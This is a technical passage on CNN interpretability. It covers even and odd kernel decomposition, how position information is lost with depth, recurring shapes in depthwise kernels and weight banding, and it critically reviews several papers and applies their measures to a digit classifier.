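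Zeiler and Fergus checked the deconvnet pictures by covering parts of some photographs with a grey square. The channel's activity dropped sharply when the square hid the area shown in the picture. This confirms that the picture showed the right area, but not that its pixel values were right. Pictures from an AlexNet-style network also showed false patterns in the second layer, which they traced to the stride of 4 in the first. They reduced the stride to 2 and the first-layer kernels from 11×11 to 7×7, and accuracy improved.

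| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Gated composed kernel | How does the unit weight the pixels of this image? |
| Softened kernel | How might it weight them in similar images? |
| Activation maximisation | Which pattern of limited strength excites it most? |
| Strongest patches | Which parts of real images excite it most? |

For the digit classifier, the strongest patches and the exact gated kernels work well together. Each channel of the second convolution has 100 positions, so the 10,000 MNIST test images provide a million 14×14 patches per channel, few enough to check them all. The patches show what varies among the inputs that excite the channel, and each patch's kernel shows which pixels raised or lowered the response. Softening is useful mainly for units whose kernels change abruptly between similar digits.

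The kernel should appear without being multiplied by the image. Multiplication makes it look more like a digit but sets every weight on a black background pixel to zero, and those weights can matter. For example, a 3 differs from an 8 partly in having gaps on the left, and negative weights in those gaps would show that ink there counts against a 3.

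## What each layer does to the image passing through it

A composed kernel combines all the layers between the pixels and a unit. We can also study a single layer by how it changes the maps it receives, for example whether it blurs them, shifts them or makes them less sensitive to the exact position of a stroke. This approach is less informative about any one unit, but it still works in deep networks, where composed kernels are hard to interpret.

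### Even and odd parts of a kernel

Any kernel is the sum of an even part, which stays the same when reversed, and an odd part, which changes sign. With the centre at position 0, the parts of a kernel w are

even(m) = (w(m) + w(−m)) / 2

odd(m) = (w(m) − w(−m)) / 2

For example, the kernel (1, 2, 3) is the sum of an even part, (2, 2, 2), and an odd part, (−1, 0, 1). The squared weights sum to 12 in the even part and 2 in the odd part, which add up to the kernel's 14. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (Frija-Altrac and Toews, 2025) calls the sum of a kernel's squared weights its energy and writes β² for the odd part's share of it, which here is 2/14, or about 0.14.

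The even part of the kernel turns a single bright pixel into three equal values centred on the same place. The odd part gives 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and ReLU removes the −1, so the pixel moves one place to the left. The whole kernel gives (3, 2, 1), which is wider than the original pixel and centred a third of a pixel to its left.

Applying the even part of a kernel repeatedly spreads a pixel into a bell curve whose width grows as the square root of depth. Applying the odd part repeatedly moves the pixel one place per layer without spreading it. If the odd part alternates with its negative, the pixel moves back and forth.

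Frija-Altrac and Toews propose that the speed, as a fraction of the maximum, equals β. For a 3-wide kernel the maximum is one pixel per layer, so the formula gives 0.38 for (1, 2, 3), close to the true value of 0.33. The supplement to the conference version of *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* reports a broader test. It mixes a flat 3×3 kernel with a horizontal gradient in different proportions and applies each mixture ten times to a single bright pixel. The shifts, in pixels, were:

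| β² | Predicted (10 × β) | With ReLU | Without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5.00 | 4.71 | 4.71 |
| 0.5 | 7.07 | 7.72 | 7.45 |
| 0.75 | 8.66 | 8.86 | 4.69 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

With ReLU, the formula is accurate to within 0.7 pixels. The speed is roughly proportional to β, the square root of the ratio of odd to total energy. The paper's abstract describes speed as linear in the ratio itself, which would predict a shift of only 2.5 pixels at β² = 0.25.

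In the table, ReLU makes no difference at β² = 0.25, because the kernel has no negative weights. In this family of kernels, negative weights appear only above β² = 0.4. Frija-Altrac and Toews therefore overstate their case when they describe these shifts as absent from convolution without ReLU. A purely odd kernel, however, does need ReLU to produce a shift. Without it, positive and negative values spread equally in both directions, and the centre, computed from absolute values, doesn't move.

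### Where the rule fails

In a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, Frija-Altarac (2025) states as a theorem that convolution with an even kernel followed by ReLU preserves the centre of mass. This is true if no weight is negative, but not in general. The even kernel (−1, 4, −1) turns two neighbouring pixels with values 1 and 3 into −1, 1, 11, −3, and ReLU leaves 1 and 11. The centre moves from three quarters of the way from the first pixel to the second to eleven twelfths. The proof adds up the responses to single pixels, which isn't valid once ReLU acts on their sum.

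An odd kernel also doesn't keep larger shapes intact as it moves them. When Frija-Altrac and Toews applied a horizontal gradient to a filled circle, the interior disappeared and only one edge kept moving. For most image content, an odd kernel is therefore better described as an edge detector.

In two dimensions, they define the even part as the average of the kernel over its eight flips and quarter-turns, and the odd part as the remainder. This definition counts some kernels as partly odd although they move nothing. A detector for horizontal lines has this form:

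| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

Half of the kernel's energy is odd, so the formula predicts a speed of 0.71 pixels per layer. But with ReLU, the kernel turns a bright pixel into a short horizontal line centred on the same place. Frija-Altarac notes a similar exception for saddle-shaped kernels. In two dimensions, β² measures asymmetry, and movement has to be computed separately.

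### The analogy with physics

Frija-Altrac and Toews compare the even part to a particle's mass and the odd part to its momentum. In special relativity, a particle's energy E, mass m and momentum p satisfy

E² = (mc²)² + (pc)²

where c is the speed of light. The kernel's energy is likewise a sum of two squares. However, this holds for any split into two perpendicular parts, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a deeper connection.

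The speed formula comes from the equations of relativity, with the kernel's β substituted for the ratio of speed to light speed. This substitution assumes the two are the same, so only measurements can support the formula. It fits the measurements fairly well for 3×3 kernels that mix a flat kernel and a gradient. With 5×5 kernels, the content never reaches the maximum speed, and 2×2 kernels behave differently from both.

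The simplest counterexample is a 3×3 kernel with a single weight next to the centre, which copies the image one pixel to the side. Its β² is 0.75, so it should move content at 0.87 pixels per layer, but the actual speed is exactly 1. The mixture with the same β² averages 0.89. The odd share alone therefore doesn't determine the speed, though splitting kernels into even and odd parts is still useful.

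### Symmetry in trained networks

Frija-Altarac classified the 3×3 kernels of VGG16 and ResNet50, both trained on ImageNet, as symmetric (β² up to 0.25), antisymmetric (β² of 0.75 or more) or mixed. The early layers were mainly antisymmetric and the deeper ones mainly symmetric. The pattern differed somewhat between the two networks, perhaps because of ResNet50's skip connections.

Random kernels provide a baseline for these results. A 3×3 kernel has three free values in its even part (centre, sides and corners) and six in its odd part, so random kernels have an average β² of 2/3. About 40% of them count as antisymmetric and only 3% as symmetric, based on the distribution that Frija-Altarac derives. Symmetric deep layers therefore depart much further from chance than antisymmetric early ones. The counts cover only the strongest tenth of the channels in the strongest tenth of each layer's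 filters, on the assumption that large weights matter most.

Gradient directions are also related across layers. In VGG16, but not in random networks, kernels tend to take input from channels whose gradients lie along the same axis as their own. Two successive gradient kernels transmit the most signal when they point the same way and the least when they are at right angles.

Frija-Altrac and Toews suggest that odd kernels explain why effective receptive fields grow during training. They say trained fields typically grow to match the theoretical field, but the fields stayed much smaller in both networks that Luo and colleagues measured. The strongest deep kernels are also less odd after training than random ones, which complicates the explanation. The thesis instead attributes the growth to aligned gradients, which is more plausible, but leaves testing this to future work.

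### Training with three components

A 3×3 kernel can be written as a weighted sum of nine fixed patterns, using the discrete cosine transform (the method behind JPEG compression). The three coarsest patterns are a flat average, a horizontal gradient and a vertical gradient. Frija-Altrac and Toews trained two networks from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and allowed only some of the patterns in the kernels. The validation accuracies were:

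| Patterns allowed | VGG16 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | 32.5% | 43.0% |
| Average and two gradients | 66.6% | 62.8% |
| Four | 68.2% | 64.1% |
| Six | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| Eight | 72.9% | 67.6% |
| All nine | 73.0% | 68.1% |

With three patterns, VGG16 kept 91% of its baseline accuracy and ResNet20 kept 92%. Frija-Altarac also trained VGG16 with only the other six patterns, and it still reached 53.5% accuracy, or 73% of the baseline, so the 91% is not the three patterns' share of what the full network does. In a fairer comparison using equal numbers of patterns, the three coarsest gave 66.6% and the three finest 30.6%, so coarse patterns are clearly more useful.

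On ImageNet, Frija-Altrac and Toews removed the six finer patterns from trained networks. Accuracy dropped significantly, then recovered to over 92% of its baseline after eight more epochs of training. So the original networks must have used the finer patterns, though retrained networks can largely do without them.

### How position information is lost with depth

Blurring makes a layer's output less dependent on exact positions. To measure this, Tomasini and colleagues compare how a layer responds to two kinds of change. One is a small random deformation, which stretches and shifts parts of the image slightly. The other is random noise that changes the pixels by the same total amount. With f(x) as the layer's output for the image x, the sensitivities are

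D = mean |f(deformed x) − f(x)|² / mean |f(x1) − f(x2)|²

G = mean |f(x + noise) − f(x)|² / mean |f(x1) − f(x2)|²

where x1 and x2 are different test images. The denominator adjusts for the overall scale of the layer's output. The ratio R = D/G is the relative sensitivity to deformation.

Moving a single bright pixel by one place shows why blurring lowers D. In the input, the squared change divided by the squared size of the original is 2, because the old and new pixels don't overlap. After one 3-wide layer with equal weights, the two outputs are (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1), so the ratio is 2/3. After two layers it is 6/19, or 0.32, and after three it is 30/141, or 0.21. The ratio falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

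The first ReLU removes negative noise values, so the remaining noise no longer averages to zero. When later layers add it up over n pixels, the sum grows in proportion to n. Without ReLU, positive and negative values would partly cancel, and the sum would grow only as √n.

Tomasini and colleagues derive how both sensitivities depend on A, the width of the effective receptive field, in networks with equal positive weights:

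| Stride | D | G | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/A² | A | 1/A³ |
| Equal to kernel size | 1/A | A | 1/A² |

The formulas were tested on images with just two bright pixels. One task was to decide whether the pixels were closer than a set distance, and another was whether they lay in the same block of a grid. The trained networks had nearly equal weights in most layers, and their sensitivities followed the formulas' predictions.

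In VGG networks trained on photographs, R also falls from layer to layer. Across many architectures trained on CIFAR-10, networks with a lower R at the output tend to make fewer errors. More surprisingly, the more accurate networks tend to be more sensitive to noise. Both correlations persisted when the training images were noisy, but they don't show that lowering R would improve a given network.

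### Pooling across positions and across channels

A network can become insensitive to deformation in two ways. Spatial pooling combines neighbouring positions, either in a pooling layer or through a kernel with nearly equal weights. Channel pooling combines channels that respond to transformed versions of the same pattern. For example, adding the outputs of a detector for upright strokes and a detector for slanted strokes gives a response that changes little when the stroke tilts.

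To separate spatial pooling from channel pooling, Tomasini and colleagues randomly shuffled the connections between the channels of successive layers without changing any kernel. This should disrupt only channel pooling. R would then fall with depth as before if the networks used only spatial pooling, and stay constant if they used only channel pooling. The result was between these two predictions for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the networks use both kinds of pooling.

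On CIFAR-10, shuffling had the most effect in layers 1, 7 and 8 of VGG11, whose kernels had not become smoother in training. This supports the interpretation, since those layers should do less spatial pooling. The separation is imperfect because shuffled channels also give kernels inputs they were not trained on, and so change which gates are open.

Even when a layer has low sensitivity to position, small differences in its output may be enough for the next layer to recover the position.

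### Recurring shapes in depthwise kernels

Depthwise layers, like those in RepLKNet, have only one kernel per channel. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) found that trained depthwise kernels fall into a few recognisable shapes, even in deep layers.

They collected over a million 5×5 kernels and over a million 7×7 kernels, subtracted each kernel's mean, and scaled each kernel to length 1. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to represent each kernel by a single number. They decoded evenly spaced numbers to see which shapes occurred, then labelled the shapes by eye. They counted a kernel as classified if its cosine similarity to a decoded shape was at least 0.7 for 7×7 kernels or 0.8 for 5×5 kernels.

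The eight main shapes for 7×7 kernels come in positive and negative versions:

- a bright centre with a dark surround, or the reverse, similar to a difference of Gaussians (a narrow bell curve minus a wider one)
- a cross, positive or negative
- a horizontal derivative of the centre-surround pattern, with opposite signs on the left and right
- a vertical derivative, with opposite signs at the top and bottom

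Two rarer shapes that resemble second derivatives bring the total to ten. Neuroscientists use similar functions to model cells in mammals' visual systems.

The method classified 97% of the kernels in the small ConvNeXt V2 and 95% in the small ConvNeXt, but only 57% in ConvMixer. Babaiee and colleagues say that more accurate models generally have more classifiable kernels. But a very large ConvNeXt V2 trained on the same data as the small one was more accurate (86.3% against 83.0%), and only 82% of its kernels were classifiable.

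The classes are also fairly broad. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees between a kernel and its template. Subtracting the mean removes the flat component, so a plain blur and a difference of Gaussians can fall into the same class, although one averages brightness and the other detects contrast.

In ConvNeXt V2, centre-surround kernels dominate the early layers. With depth, first derivatives become rarer and crosses more common, until crosses make up most of the last layer. VGG16 and ResNet50 show a similar shift towards symmetric kernels. EfficientNet-B4 has few crosses, but one of its layers contains many off-centre squares. These squares appeared again when Babaiee and colleagues retrained the network from two random starting points.

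Random samples of ordinary kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet showed no such patterns. This is compatible with the importance of coarse patterns in VGG16 and ResNet50, because kernels can be smooth on average without falling into separate groups. Kernel size may also partly explain the absence of patterns, since many ordinary kernels are 3×3 and the autoencoder didn't work well on 3×3 depthwise kernels either. A simpler clustering method found similar shapes in those depthwise kernels, but it always returns the requested number of groups, so its results are weaker evidence that the groups are distinct.

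### Horizontal bands in the last layer

Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's final map with its average and so discards the remaining positional information. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss, Schubert and colleagues (2021) found unusual horizontal stripes in the last convolution before this step. The stripes appeared in nearly all units when they reduced each unit's weights to three colours by matrix factorisation. InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 had these stripes, but AlexNet, which has no such pooling, did not.

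When a unit's weights form horizontal stripes, they vary with vertical position but hardly with horizontal position. Petrov and colleagues suggest that this preserves spatial information that pooling would otherwise destroy. For example, a unit with positive weights for sky in its top row and for grass in its bottom row responds when sky lies above grass. Averaging then removes the location of this pattern but keeps the information that the sky was above the grass.

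They tested the idea on a simpler network that reliably develops bands:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Rotate all images by 90 degrees | Bands become vertical |
| Remove global average pooling | Bands disappear |
| Average along rows only | Bands disappear from the last layer but are clear in the one before |

The rotation shows that the direction of the bands comes from the photographs. Removing the pooling is harder to interpret, because it gives the final layer 49 times as many weights and the network overfitted. Averaging along rows is a better control because it gives that layer only seven times as many weights. It keeps vertical position, so the last layer doesn't need bands, but Petrov and colleagues were surprised that they remained in the layer before it, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

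Retraining InceptionV1 and ResNet50 with the first two changes gave the same results. In VGG19, the bands rotated with the images but remained when the pooling was removed. VGG19 is an awkward comparison, though, because its standard version passes a 7×7 map to the fully connected layers instead of a global average. Pooling therefore seems to encourage bands but may not be the only cause.

### Applying the measures to the digit classifier

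The digit classifier has 102 convolution kernels, six in the first layer and 96 in the second, which is few enough to split every one into even and odd parts. For 5×5 kernels, the random baseline for β² is 0.76, because only 6 of the 25 free values belong to the even part. A trained kernel with β² = 0.5 would be more symmetric than a typical random kernel. In the second layer, the split would help to show which kernels average a first-layer pattern over a neighbourhood and which compare its strength on opposite sides. The centre of a kernel's positive weights is a better measure of how far it moves a bright pixel than the speed formula.

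Sensitivity to deformation and noise is easy to measure after every layer. These measurements would show how much of the tolerance to small shifts comes from the pooling layers and how much from the trained kernels, which composed kernels for single images don't show. The shuffling test is also simple, because the six channels that feed the second convolution have 720 possible orders, and all of them can be tested.

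The network has no depthwise layers and too few kernels for a cluster analysis. But each of the six first-layer channels has only one kernel, so one could compare these kernels with the centre-surround and derivative shapes. This would replace labels such as "edge detector" with a measured similarity.

Weight banding is unlikely in the standard digit classifier, because the 120-unit layer has separate weights for all 25 positions of the final map. One could test this by replacing that map with 16 channel averages, retraining the network and looking for bands in the second convolution. A 6 and a 9 contain similar parts in a different order, so the convolutions would have to record that order before averaging. But the second convolution's fields are only 14 pixels wide, while the digits can be 20 pixels tall, so accuracy would probably drop whether or not bands appeared.
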